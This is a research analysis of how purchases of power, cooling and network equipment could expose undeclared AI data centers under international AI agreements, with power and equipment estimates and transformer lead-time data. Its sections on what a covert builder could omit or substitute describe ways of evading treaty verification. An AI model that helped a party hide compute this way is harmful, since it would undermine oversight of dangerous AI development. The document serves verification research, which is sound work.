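# Purchases of power, cooling, network and memory equipment as evidence of hidden AI data centers

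## Why purchases other than chips could reveal a hidden AI data center

An AI data center is one or more buildings that house thousands of specialized processors, called AI chips or accelerators, for training and running AI models. Several groups of researchers have proposed international agreements to limit or supervise the largest of these data centers. Each party to such an agreement would need a way to verify that the others comply. Most of the proposed checks start with the chips. Few factories in the world can make them, so a verifier could in principle count the chips as they leave the factory and follow each one to a declared site.

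Counting chips fails for chips that never entered the count. A party may have stockpiled them before the agreement began, smuggled them in, or made them domestically. If it then secretly builds a data center with them, it has undeclared compute, which is AI computing capacity that it did not report as the agreement required. Chip records alone will not show where that capacity is.

Existing records don't show who owns many AI chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing hardware, could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would account for much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving on the order of a million chips with no known owner. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial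 Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that smugglers have likely taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia accelerator, into China.

Even the low end of that estimate would fill one very large site. A useful reference point is a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents in one place, where one H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single H100. The cluster's owner still has to power, cool and network it, which takes heavy equipment that most buyers must order from a supplier. Those orders can leave traces in the supplier's books, customs files or bank records, even if the chips left none.

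### The equipment between the grid and the chip

Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) estimate in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that 100,000 H100s draw about 70 MW. The rest of the servers and the network push the total toward 150 MW. That much electricity usually arrives at transmission voltage, which is far too high for a server. A large power transformer, a custom-built unit usually rated above about 100 MVA, lowers the voltage, and smaller transformers nearer the racks lower it further. Switchgear between the transformers consists of breakers and switches that connect, isolate and protect the circuits. Backup generators, mostly diesel, supply power when the grid fails. Some sites run without the grid on captive power, which gas turbines or gas engines generate on site for that one customer.

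Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat inside the servers. In a liquid-cooled hall, coolant distribution units (pumps with heat exchangers) circulate liquid through the racks to carry the heat away. Chillers or cooling towers outside then release it into the air.

Accelerators training a large model constantly exchange intermediate results, so they also need a dense network. Switches direct this traffic, and a switch with more ports (a higher radix) can connect more machines directly. Copper cable between racks works only up to about 3 meters, according to Teague and colleagues. Longer links use optical fiber, commonly with a plug-in module at each end, called an optical transceiver, that converts electrical signals to light and back. Teague and colleagues cite a design for 8,192 accelerators that uses 256 switches to connect the servers and another 36 to connect those switches to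 each other.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacked memory that chip makers package beside the processor, so it is bought at an earlier stage, when the accelerator is made. Koopmanschap and Barten count only three producers: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Because stockpiled or smuggled accelerators already contain their HBM, a suspicious HBM purchase can reveal a party that makes its own accelerators but not one that smuggled them.

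### Five tests of a useful indicator

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) say in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that verification should provide "early and reliable warning signs". They mean that the verifier would very probably notice a violation before the violator gains a meaningful advantage. They set no criteria for individual pieces of equipment, but five tests follow from their standard: the equipment should have few suppliers, give long warning, be specific to AI data centers, be hard to substitute, and be visible to a verifier outside the buyer's country.

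The fewer suppliers a product has, the fewer order books a verifier would have to watch. Teague and colleagues compare underwater data centers with those on land. An underwater data center needs a pressure hull, and only about 14 to 17 countries can design and build full-sized submarines. It also needs a submarine power cable, which perhaps 20 to 30 of the world's roughly 60 cable-laying ships can lay. A data center on land needs concrete, structural steel and ventilation contractors, which tens of thousands of firms can provide. The same researchers warn that many yards might one day mass-produce underwater capsules, which would reduce the monitoring advantage.

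Warning time is the period between the moment a purchase could come to notice and the moment the cluster starts work. People easily confuse it with lead time, the period from order to delivery. The two are related as follows:

warning time = lead time − delay before notice + time from delivery to start of work

Suppose that a transformer arrives 24 months after it is ordered and that the cluster starts 6 months after that. A verifier who learns of the order 3 months after it is placed has 27 months of warning, while one who first sees the transformer in a customs record on the day of delivery has 6 months.

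There are other reasons why a long lead time is not enough to make an item a good indicator. The buyer may have ordered it before the agreement existed, when nobody had reason to look, or may divert a unit from a declared power station. A government that controls a transformer factory can move its own order to the front of the queue. Long waits also often mean that many customers want the same item, which makes the hidden site's order hard to distinguish from legitimate ones. An item that arrives in weeks but has almost no use outside AI data centers could be a better indicator, provided that somebody notices the order at once.

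A purchase is stronger evidence of a hidden AI data center if the item is specific, meaning that people rarely buy it for anything other than a large AI data center. Electrical equipment tends not to be specific. Scher and colleagues say that aluminum smelters and desalination plants need about as much power as a large data center, and suggest that inspectors might have to visit every smelter to make sure that nobody has refitted it as a data center.

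Large cooling equipment is stronger evidence of a hidden data center than small cooling equipment, especially when it is going to a small building. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, drawing about 10 MW, would fit into roughly 2,000 square meters but need cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Small buildings rarely have cooling towers. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have one, compared with 43% of larger buildings. A site with a tenth of the capacity would need only air-cooled chillers, which hospitals, hotels and supermarkets also buy. Koopmanschap and Barten focus on what satellites can detect. The mismatch between equipment and building size should be just as visible in purchase records, but only if the verifier also knows which building the equipment is going to. This information could come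 from an end-use declaration, a signed statement from the buyer of what an item is for and where it will be installed.

Even a rare and specific item is a poor indicator if the buyer can do without it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) notes that US naval reactors generate tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity. A state with such reactors could power a cluster with one or more of them and perhaps never order a transformer for a grid connection. Fiber links are harder to avoid because copper links only work over short distances, but every modern data center buys fiber, so these purchases do little to distinguish an AI data center from any other.

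Lastly, the verifier must be able to detect the purchase from abroad. Wasil and colleagues suggest that governments search customs data for imports of critical hardware that exceed what a region's declared sites could need. Their example is a surge in graphics processors, but the same comparison would work for transceivers or chillers. They cite the precedent of Blue Lantern, a US State Department program that checks commercial arms exports before licensing, before shipment and after delivery. They also name obvious ways around such monitoring, including local manufacture and shell companies. Local manufacture is the more serious problem for equipment, because a domestic sale crosses no border and creates no foreign record. A verifier would then depend on spies and whistleblowers inside the supplier.

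### Supplier information in verification proposals

Published proposals discuss monitoring these purchases only briefly. In an appendix to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) sketches how inspectors might account for every cutting-edge AI chip, using methods with close analogues in nuclear arms control. For undeclared data centers, he lists satellites and other national intelligence means, challenge inspections, and, in a single line, monitoring the procurement of equipment for building and operating data centers, without specifying which equipment. His overview of the scheme mentions procurement monitoring only for sites upstream in the supply chain, alongside the accounting of chip-making machines. The nuclear precedent is more developed. The 2015 nuclear deal required Iran to get approval for a wide range of nuclear-related imports.

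Two years later, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) identified six main layers of verification, ranging from security features on the chip to whistleblower programs and national intelligence, and 15 supplementary mechanisms. One of the 15 is information from data center suppliers. They write that suppliers' public statements and private documents could help expose a hidden site because data centers contain many specialized components besides chips. They call these mechanisms supplementary because each is either too limited to settle any verification question by itself or clearly open to circumvention, even when done well.

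Baker and colleagues argue that an attempt to evade a weak detection mechanism may trigger a stronger one. For example, a party that puts its data center under water to hide it from satellites may have to hire one of the few companies experienced in such work, and people inside that company could talk. This risk depends on such companies being scarce. Teague and colleagues consider underwater sites a less likely route for evasion than underground or disguised sites on land, where ordinary contractors can do much of the work. But Baker and colleagues argue that even an underground or disguised site would probably cost more than an open one and involve more accomplices, any of whom could inform on it.

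Scher and Thiergart include purchases of "other data center components" in their entry on financial intelligence, along with raw materials and chips. They rate the method as highly feasible within a year, assuming very strong political will, but have low confidence in most such ratings. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of sales records from chip makers, distributors, and server and rack vendors such as Dell and Supermicro. They don't list makers of transformers, chillers or generators, although they suggest interviewing ventilation technicians and hardware vendors.

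The most recent overview, by Koopmanschap and Barten, has the same gap. It compares eight proposals, including all of those above except Baker's 2023 study and the underwater analysis, and sorts their policies into tables. The table on detecting hidden capacity has rows for satellites, aircraft, power consumption, whistleblowers and the employment of researchers, but none for equipment purchases. Financial intelligence appears in a different table, on the acquisition of new chips, and the text mentions "sales records" in passing. Yet Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden capacity is the first part of verification to fail as the size of a dangerous cluster shrinks. They cannot rule out that a party could conceal 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

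### The argument for tracking chips instead

One reason for this neglect is the view that verifiers should focus mainly on tracking chips rather than finding buildings. Scher and Thiergart give three arguments for this view in an appendix.

They note that a violator could split 100,000 H100s among 20 sites of 5,000 each, because distributed training lets separate sites work on one model. They use a 30% increase in cost as an illustration and consider it well within a state's budget. Each site would draw about 6 MW, as much as some 5,500 American homes, and they expect that a state could conceal the distinctive parts of a cooling plant that size. Efficiency gains make detection harder still. Chip performance per watt improves about 1.6 times a year, by the figure they cite, so the computing capacity that takes 150 MW of H100s would need only about 37 MW with chips three years newer.

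They also argue that a rule based on data center size would be too broad, because an AI agreement regulates AI chips and most data centers have few or none. They cite a 2024 estimate that over 80% of data center power went to work other than AI. A rule that opened every site above 5 MW to inspection would cover hundreds or thousands of irrelevant buildings, some of which house classified government networks. Finally, they argue that the chip supply chain is narrow, with fewer than 20 plants able to make AI chips.

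The supply chain argument is strong for chips that have not been made yet but much weaker for existing ones. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that millions of AI chips are in circulation, with no central register that they know of. If a hidden cluster uses stockpiled or smuggled chips, chip tracking has already failed or came too late. Scher and Thiergart also think that agreements would benefit from monitoring both chips and data center construction, and that searching for data centers may work if only very large ones matter. Their example threshold is 50,000 chips, half the size of the reference cluster.

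The objection about precision applies fully to equipment, because a chiller is less closely tied to the regulated activity than a data center is. The objection is weaker if the verifier uses purchases only to decide where to inspect, and relies on the inspection for proof.

Training distributed across many small sites is harder to detect, and it hides power and cooling purchases better than network purchases. A 6 MW site can manage without a large power transformer, and its generators and chillers would look like those of a hospital or a factory. Twenty such sites would still need switches and transceivers for 100,000 accelerators, plus fast links between sites, so a verifier who could add up a country's network purchases might notice a surplus that no single site would reveal. Even this would not detect very small clusters. Scher and colleagues want to prohibit any concentration of more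 than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, but nobody could distinguish the fans, cables and breakers for a cluster of 17 from ordinary purchases.

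## Engineering estimates of the power and cooling equipment a hidden cluster needs

The power and cooling equipment a hidden cluster needs depends on how much electricity it draws, which engineers can estimate fairly well from the number and type of accelerators.

### Power demand

One H100 can draw 700 W, so 100,000 of them draw 70 MW. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, estimate that the ordinary processors, network cards and power supplies in the servers draw about 575 W per H100, which adds 57.5 MW. They allow roughly 10% more for storage, switches and other computing equipment. These figures add up to 140 MW, although they give the total as about 150 MW. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for estimating data center capacity uses 14% instead of 10%, which brings the total to 145 MW.

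All of this is IT power, the power that goes into computing equipment. Cooling, electrical losses and lighting add to it. Data center engineers express this overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the power of the whole site divided by its IT power. Epoch AI normally assumes a PUE at peak load of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else.

| Part of the reference cluster | Assumption | Power |
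|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 100,000 at 700 W | 70 MW |
| Rest of the servers | 575 W per accelerator | 57.5 MW |
| Storage, network and other computing equipment | 14% of server power | 18 MW |
| **IT power** | | **145 MW** |
| Cooling, electrical losses and lighting | 20–40% of IT power | 29–58 MW |
| **Whole site at full rated load** | | **174–203 MW** |

Real clusters draw less, because an equipment rating is an upper limit. An Nvidia server with eight H100s is rated at 10.2 kW. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) reports that researchers measured a maximum of 8.48 kW on one such server during training. At that level the 12,500 servers in the reference cluster would draw 106 MW. With the same allowances for other equipment and cooling, the whole site would draw 145 to 169 MW.

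Published figures for similar clusters differ mainly because they measure different things. Patel and Nishball's 150 MW is IT power at full load, without cooling. Parshall estimates that a site with 20,000 H100s draws 32 MW on average, including cooling, which scales to 160 MW for the reference cluster. Parshall adds 60% for cooling but gives a range of 30% to 110%, which would put the reference cluster between 130 MW and 210 MW. Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball (2024), in *Datacenter Anatomy Part 1*, put the IT power of a cluster of 20,840 H100s at 25.9 MW, which scales to only 124 MW.

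A supply of 150 MW is a reasonable minimum for an efficiently cooled site running all 100,000 H100s at full speed. A cautious engineer would plan for 175 to 200 MW.

### Transformers, switchgear and generators

The equipment counts below assume the 150 MW minimum and a PUE of 1.2, which leaves 125 MW for computing equipment. They include no spares unless noted.

Manufacturers rate transformers in megavolt-amperes (MVA), the product of voltage and current. The usable power in megawatts is slightly lower, and its ratio to the MVA figure is called the power factor. Ontiveros and colleagues say that the difference is typically 5% but that data center operators often allow for 10%. At 5%, a 150 MW site needs 158 MVA, which two 80 MVA transformers can supply, and Ontiveros and colleagues add a third as a spare in the same example. At 10%, the site needs 167 MVA, or two units of about 85 MVA. A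 site built for 203 MW, also at 10%, would need 226 MVA, which means three 80 MVA units, or four with a spare.

Transformers of this size are below 100 MVA, the usual threshold for a "large power transformer". Ontiveros and colleagues describe 50 to 100 MVA as the typical range for high-voltage transformers, so a verifier who watched only for orders above 100 MVA could miss the reference cluster.

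The main transformers deliver power at 11 to 33 kilovolts, and smaller ones beside the server halls lower it to 415 volts. The smaller units are usually rated at 2.5 or 3 MVA, so a site that needs 167 MVA would use 56 to 67 of them. Ontiveros and colleagues describe a Microsoft building that they believe has 48 MW of IT power in five halls. Each hall has four 3 MVA transformers. At the same ratio, 125 MW of IT power would take 52 transformers, which is close to the first estimate.

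Each of the smaller transformers feeds its own low-voltage switchboard, so the site also needs 56 to 67 switchboards. The amount of medium-voltage switchgear, which sits between the two sets of transformers, depends more on the layout. If the halls were the size of Microsoft's, there would be 13, and two separate feeds to each would take 26 outgoing circuit breakers. Those breakers could sit in two line-ups (rows of adjoining switchgear cabinets), one for each main transformer.

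Backup generators at large data centers usually produce 2 to 3 MW each, so keeping the whole site running during a grid failure would take 50 to 75 of them. A 3 MW generator has more than 4,000 horsepower, about as much as a locomotive.

### Cooling equipment

The reference cluster's computing equipment draws 125 MW of electricity, so the cluster has to remove at least that much heat. The number of cooling machines this takes depends on the design.

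Air-cooled chillers stand outdoors and blow the heat into the air with fans. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a profile of a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, lists 121 air-cooled chillers that could support about 200 MW, or 1.65 MW each. The reference cluster would need 76 chillers of that size. The 200 MW figure is Epoch AI's estimate from satellite images. Based on the specifications of such equipment, the true capacity could be half or twice the estimate, although Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice.

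Water-cooled chillers are much bigger. *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues, 2025) says that 15 MW units are common in large data centers and some reach 20 MW, so the reference cluster would need seven to nine. These chillers pass the heat to cooling towers outside. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, with seven towers that together can remove about 210 MW. At 30 MW per tower, the reference cluster would need five.

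The owner also needs equipment to collect the heat inside the building. Fan walls, which are banks of large fans with cooling coils, handle 500 to 600 kW each, so an air-cooled hall would need 208 to 250 of them. Coolant distribution units for liquid-cooled servers typically handle more than 1 MW each, so a liquid-cooled site would need at most 125.

The choice of chiller alone changes the order from 76 machines to fewer than ten. A verifier who counts machines could easily misjudge a site, so total cooling capacity in megawatts is better to track.

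### Comparison with two real data centers

In its original form, Colossus 1, also in Memphis, was similar to the reference cluster. Elon Musk's xAI began converting a disused Electrolux factory in April 2024, and by early September the site had 100,000 H100-equivalents and 139 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. The 139 MW figure is close to the 145 MW above but only weakly confirms it, because Epoch AI can calculate IT power from the number of chips in much the same way.

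The local utility's records are better evidence. Memphis Light, Gas and Water's *2025 xAI Update* (2025) reports that xAI asked for grid power in two successive blocks of 150 MW. The site had about 200,000 accelerators by then, so xAI was asking for 150 MW per 100,000 accelerators. A substation already at the factory supplied only 8 MW of the first block, and a new one supplied the other 142 MW.

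xAI eventually installed far more than the minimum. Epoch AI estimates that the site now has 340 MW of IT power. Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, lists 300 MW of grid power and 12 gas turbines that can generate another 198 MW in its profile *Colossus 1 & 2*. Together, the grid and turbines can supply almost 1.5 times the IT power, not counting 119 large battery units.

Stargate Abilene in Texas, which Oracle equips and OpenAI uses, has eight buildings with 103 MW of IT power each. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the newer Nvidia chips in the first building are equivalent to 127,000 H100s. Epoch AI collected six estimates of one building's total power draw, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. That implies a PUE of 1.43, slightly above the table's upper assumption. Abilene uses air-cooled chillers, which tend to need more power than evaporative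 cooling.

Abilene's newer substation also uses bigger transformers than the reference design. *Abilene Data Center Development*, by the contractor Mortenson, describes a 1,000 MW substation with five main transformers. Each must carry 200 MW, or 250 MW if one of the five is the spare. A single transformer of that size could supply the whole reference cluster. The minimum purchase could therefore be two medium-sized transformers or one very large one, and a monitoring rule would have to cover both.

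### Clusters of 10,000 and 1,000

The next table applies the same assumptions to smaller clusters of H100s.

| Equipment | 100,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power for the whole site | 150 MW | 15 MW | 1.5 MW |
| Transformer capacity | 167 MVA | 17 MVA | 1.7 MVA |
| High-voltage transformers | 2 of about 85 MVA | 1 of about 20 MVA, or none | None |
| Transformers of 2.5–3 MVA | 56–67 | 6–7 | 1 |
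| Backup generators of 2–3 MW | 50–75 | 5–8 | 1 |
| Heat from computing equipment | 125 MW | 12.5 MW | 1.25 MW |
| Air-cooled chillers of 1.65 MW | 76 | 8 | 1 |
| Or water-cooled chillers of 15–20 MW | 7–9 | 1 | Too large for the site |

Few buyers need equipment on the scale of the first column. Parshall estimates that on the order of fifty industrial sites in the United States draw 150 MW or more on average, not counting data centers and cryptocurrency mines. They include refineries, steel mills, metal smelters and semiconductor plants, and about half generate their own power. A new site of that size, or a large expansion of an old one, would stand out to a verifier who had a list of orders.

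A cluster of 10,000 H100s may not need a high-voltage transformer, because a utility can deliver 15 MW at medium voltage. Parshall puts the load of a typical American distribution line at about 6 MW, so the owner would probably need several lines or a dedicated one. The utility would know about the request, but it receives similar ones from factories. Ordinary commercial data centers are also this big. Ontiveros and colleagues give 10 to 30 MW as the usual range for a facility that rents space to large customers. An order for half a dozen small transformers and eight chillers would look normal from either kind of buyer.

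A cluster of 1,000 H100s needs about one of each item. Data center designers choose transformers of around 3 MVA and generators of around 3 MW because many industries use those sizes, which makes them cheap and easy to get. The owner of a cluster this small may not have to buy any of this equipment, because they could rent a room that already has power and cooling. Ontiveros and colleagues say that customers typically lease 1 to 5 MW at a time in larger commercial data centers.

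The small transformers are ordinary equipment, whatever the size of the cluster. The reference cluster differs from a shopping center only in how many it needs, and a buyer can hide that number by splitting the order into smaller ones.

### More efficient chips

Newer chips do the same work with less electricity. Nvidia's GB200 draws 1,200 W per chip, compared with 700 W for the H100, according to SemiAnalysis' *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, but Epoch AI counts each GB200 chip as about 2.5 H100-equivalents. Parshall calculates that a liquid-cooled server with four GB200 chips is rated at about 0.66 kW per H100-equivalent, roughly half the figure for an H100 server.

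The saving at real sites has been somewhat smaller. The first cluster at Colossus 2 had 110,000 GB200 chips, equivalent to 278,000 H100s, and the company reported that it used about 210 MW for computing. Epoch AI interprets this figure as covering the servers alone, which comes to 0.76 kW per H100-equivalent. The next table adds the rest of the computing equipment and scales each site to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

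| Hardware | IT power per H100-equivalent | IT power for the reference cluster |
|---|---|---|
| H100s at Colossus 1, 2024 | 1.39 kW | 139 MW |
| GB200s at Colossus 2, 2025 | 0.86 kW | 86 MW |
| GB200s in Abilene's first building, 2025 | 0.81 kW | 81 MW |
| Buildings due in late 2028 | 0.33 kW | 33 MW |

The last row comes from Epoch AI's projection for a Stargate site in Shackelford County, Texas. Each of the two buildings due there in October and November 2028 would have 140 MW of IT power and hold more than 410,000 H100-equivalents. At that efficiency, the reference cluster would need 33 MW of IT power and 40 to 46 MW for its whole site. One transformer of about 50 MVA could supply it, and about 20 air-cooled chillers could cool it.

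A separate calculation gives almost the same answer. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says xAI is targeting 50 million H100 equivalent AI GPUs* estimates that 50 million H100-equivalents would draw 35 GW using H100s but about 9.4 GW using Rubin Ultras, a later Nvidia design. Both figures cover only the chips. At the Rubin Ultra rate, 100,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 19 MW. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.74 to allow for the rest of the server and other computing equipment, which gives a total of 33 MW.

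Estimates for three years ahead are more speculative. Between Abilene's first building and the 2028 buildings, efficiency would improve by about a third each year. Another year at that pace would cut the reference cluster's IT power to 25 MW by late 2029. It would be about 21 MW at the faster rate of 1.6 times a year that Scher and Thiergart cite. A site that needed two large transformers and 76 chillers in 2024 would then need roughly the same equipment as a cluster of 15,000 to 20,000 H100s.

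An evader could get most of the power savings of newer chips without liquid cooling. Parshall's figures for an air-cooled Nvidia server with eight B200 chips, which are from the same generation as the GB200, work out to about 0.79 kW per H100-equivalent. Parshall argues that newer chips still give an evader little overall benefit because the most efficient designs need specialized liquid-cooling equipment, which is a disadvantage for an evader who wants to buy only ordinary air conditioning.

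A more important limit is that the builder must have the new chips. A party that stockpiled 100,000 H100s before an agreement will still need about 150 MW to run them in 2029. The strength of equipment purchases as evidence of a hidden cluster would therefore depend on the age of its chips, and the evidence will be weaker if an agreement begins later.

### What a covert builder could leave out

Commercial data centers buy a lot of equipment to avoid interruptions. Customers expect it, but a secret training cluster has no customers.

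Backup generators are the easiest large item to omit. Epoch AI says that some data centers, increasingly including the largest AI sites, have much less backup capacity than their peak load. Plans for one data center Amazon is building for the AI company Anthropic include 238 emergency diesel generators, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Abilene's developer chose gas turbines for backup instead, according to Crusoe's *An inside look at the Abilene AI data center* (2025).

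A training cluster can tolerate power cuts better than most data centers because it regularly saves its progress. In an example from Patel and Nishball, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators saves its work every 100 steps, and each step takes two seconds, so a failure would destroy at most about 200 seconds of work. The main loss from a power cut would be the time spent waiting for the power to return and restarting the machines. On a reliable grid, a covert builder might accept those delays to avoid ordering 50 generators.

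The builder could also do without spares. Leaving out the third 80 MVA transformer would avoid one conspicuous order, but if one of the other two failed, the cluster would lose half its supply. Ontiveros and colleagues wrote in 2024 that replacements took more than 12 months. Large commercial data centers also typically install two complete sets of the battery systems that supply power until the generators start, but one set would be enough if the owner accepted more downtime.

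Batteries may be harder to give up entirely. A training cluster's power draw rises and falls sharply because all its accelerators switch between calculating and exchanging data at the same time. SemiAnalysis' *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt Scale* cites a Google chart in which the swings reach about 15 MW at an AI data center, compared with 1.5 MW at an ordinary cloud data center. A strong grid might absorb these swings, but a builder who relied on a few on-site generators would probably need batteries or some other buffer.

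Every site has to convert electricity to a voltage that servers can use, protect the circuits and remove the heat, but it can do this without some of the largest equipment. Colossus 2 had no utility power as of May 2026, according to Cleanview. Gas turbines at a former power station nearby supplied it through medium-voltage lines. A covert site supplied this way could avoid buying high-voltage transformers, but it would have to buy turbines. A site with enough cold water can also avoid chillers and cooling towers. Teague and colleagues report that Project Natick, Microsoft's experimental underwater data center, used only 3% of its power for cooling. It still needed heat exchangers to transfer the heat to the sea.

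The equipment that a builder can't avoid is mostly the least distinctive, which makes a verifier's job harder. Nearly every version of the reference cluster needs dozens of small transformers, their switchgear, and pumps or fans to carry away 125 MW of heat. A builder can find substitutes for all the items that would attract more attention, such as high-voltage transformers, rows of chillers and fleets of generators.

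These estimates give the minimum equipment that a builder of a given cluster must obtain, but they can't show whether the builder would need to place a new order or whether anyone would notice it. In 2024, for example, Mortenson expanded Abilene's first substation by moving in a main transformer from another substation nearby. At the second substation, it installed three temporary transformers so that the site could have full power before the permanent ones arrived.

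## Supply data on transformers and switchgear

Large power transformers take years to arrive, so an order for one could give early warning of a hidden data center. The reference cluster needs two high-voltage transformers of about 85 MVA, about 60 smaller ones, and switchgear. How useful these orders are as a warning depends on why the wait is so long and how many other customers are waiting.

### Why large transformers take so long

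A large power transformer can be the size of a two-story house and weigh as much as 400 tons, according to Fortune's *America’s grid upgrade hinges on a 400-ton machine designed in the 1800s* (2026). Manufacturers design each one for its destination, and a transformer built for one high-voltage system would rarely fit another, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Unnoticed Component That Could Cripple America’s Grid* explains. Utilities therefore keep few spares.

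A transformer's core is a stack of thin sheets of grain-oriented electrical steel. Steelmakers roll and heat this steel so that its crystals line up in one direction, which reduces the energy lost each time the magnetic field reverses. Only one mill in the United States makes it. Alimento (2026), in *America Makes The Wrong Steel For Its Transformer Supply Chain*, calls the steel one of the main bottlenecks in the supply chain. Scrap is a poor substitute because melting an old core destroys the crystal alignment.

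Workers wind insulated copper conductors into coils, fit them around the transformer's core, dry the assembly to remove moisture from the insulation, and seal it in a tank of oil. Bushings, the insulated terminals that carry current through the tank wall, come from specialist suppliers with their own order backlogs. Patel (2026), in *Can U.S. High-Voltage Grid Equipment Supply Keep Pace With 765-kV Expansion*, reports lead times of two years for bushings alone.

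The factory then tests the finished transformer at voltages well above its normal rating, including surges that imitate lightning. If the transformer fails, workers have to take it apart. The heaviest units travel without their oil, on special railcars or trailers, and only along routes whose bridges can bear the load.

Building a transformer takes time, but buyers probably spend most of the wait in a queue. Manufacturers still build transformers much as they did in the 19th century, yet waits doubled or tripled between 2019 and 2025, according to a Wood Mackenzie estimate cited in *Data center surge is driving up transformer costs* (Behr, 2025). The US Department of Energy blames pent-up demand after the pandemic, trouble recruiting and training workers, and shortages of components, electrical steel, aluminum and copper.

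If waits in 2019 were a third to a half as long as today's, a state that moved its own order to the front of the queue might get a transformer in about a year. The order would then give less than half the warning that average lead times suggest.

### Current lead times

Wood Mackenzie, an energy research firm, surveyed orders by utilities and developers in 2025, and *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports the averages. *Grid Supply Chain Security* (Climate Leadership Council, 2026) gives one figure from 2026, and *Transformer shortages are straining America’s power grid* (Dunlop, 2026) cites another from the consultancy PwC. *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion* (Yao and Dvorkin, 2026) relies on a 2024 report by a US government laboratory for the smaller transformers that serve local customers.

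| Type of transformer | Lead time | Date of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator step-up, which connects a power plant to the grid | 144 weeks on average | 2025 | Wood Mackenzie, in Global Data Center Hub |
| Large power transformers | 128 weeks on average | 2025 | Wood Mackenzie, in Global Data Center Hub |
| High-capacity units | Up to four years | May 2026 | PwC, in Dunlop |
| Transformers in general | 2.5 years on average | November 2026 | Climate Leadership Council |
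| Distribution transformers | Up to two years | 2024 | Yao and Dvorkin |

The average of 2.5 years, or 130 weeks, has barely changed since 2025, but it rose quickly before that. In June 2024, *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers*, a draft report by the US government advisory council NIAC, assumed that 120 weeks was the extreme end of the range. Alimento says that some utilities now order five years ahead, but that figure reflects how far ahead buyers plan rather than how long factories take.

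The reference cluster's two main transformers might arrive sooner than these averages suggest. Hitachi is expanding US production of small and medium-sized transformers, from 10 to 160 MVA and for voltages up to 230 kilovolts (Walton, 2026, *Hitachi to double US production of small and medium-sized power transformers*). More factories of this kind would shorten the wait for transformers, and so reduce the advance warning that an order gives of a new data center.

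A data center building takes roughly two years to construct, according to Global Data Center Hub. With a 128-week wait for transformers, a builder who wants both ready at the same time has to order the transformer about six months before construction starts. A verifier who learned of the order promptly would have a lead before satellite images could show construction. A builder who converts an old factory would have to order much further ahead. xAI had 100,000 H100-equivalents in its Memphis factory about five months after starting the conversion, so a covert builder on the same schedule would have to order about two years before starting work, or find transformers outside the normal queue.

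### Switchgear

High-voltage switchgear is on the grid side of the main transformers. Its circuit breakers must interrupt very large currents at transmission voltage. Some companies that build large transformers, including Hitachi Energy and Siemens Energy, also make these breakers. Many electrical firms assemble medium-voltage switchgear from fairly standard breakers.

The Cobb County Courier's *Supply-chain delays, rising equipment prices threaten electricity grid* describes delays for switchgear similar to those for transformers. This is weak evidence about any particular class of switchgear, because the article defines the term to include everything from large circuit breakers to fuses. High-voltage breakers could plausibly take two years or more, since they need specialist factories. Medium-voltage equipment should arrive sooner because more firms can make it, and the reference cluster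 needs only about 26 outgoing medium-voltage breakers. A verifier shouldn't count on either type of switchgear to give more warning than the main transformers would.

### The Johns Hopkins forecast

Yao and Dvorkin, of Johns Hopkins University, published a study in November 2026 of how far US shortages could grow by 2030. In the preprint, they first estimate how much equipment the country needs each year:

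total needed = new capacity + replacements for older equipment that fails that year

The study estimates replacements from how long equipment lasts, and the lifetimes in its main case imply that half of all transformers fail within about 46 years. It then multiplies the capacity needed by the tons of steel, copper and eight other materials that each type of equipment contains per unit of capacity, and compares the result with the materials that US manufacturers are likely to get. A model divides those materials among the types of equipment, supplying grid transformers first.

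Under high growth, the United States would need 739 GVA of grid transformers in 2030 (1 GVA is 1,000 MVA) and would be 107 GVA, or 14.5%, short. The shortfall for all the equipment in the study, which also includes solar inverters, backup power supplies and vehicle chargers, would be 270 GVA, or 28.5%. Under moderate growth, there would be just enough grid transformers.

Yao and Dvorkin also model a trade disruption that cuts materials from less predictable partner countries by 70%. The transformer shortfall rises to 25% and the total shortfall to 36%. Tuddenham (2026), in *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*, describes the 36% as the shortage of everything except transformers, but the preprint's figure includes them.

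Tuddenham also reports that data centers could account for as much as two-thirds of the gap. The preprint doesn't give that share. Its figures for equipment on the customer's side, which covers data centers and vehicle chargers, add up to 42 GVA of the 270 GVA gap, or 15%. In the model, 67% of the need for that equipment goes unmet, and somebody may have mistaken this number for a share of the total gap. Alternatively, the two-thirds may also include the power plants and grid connections that data centers require.

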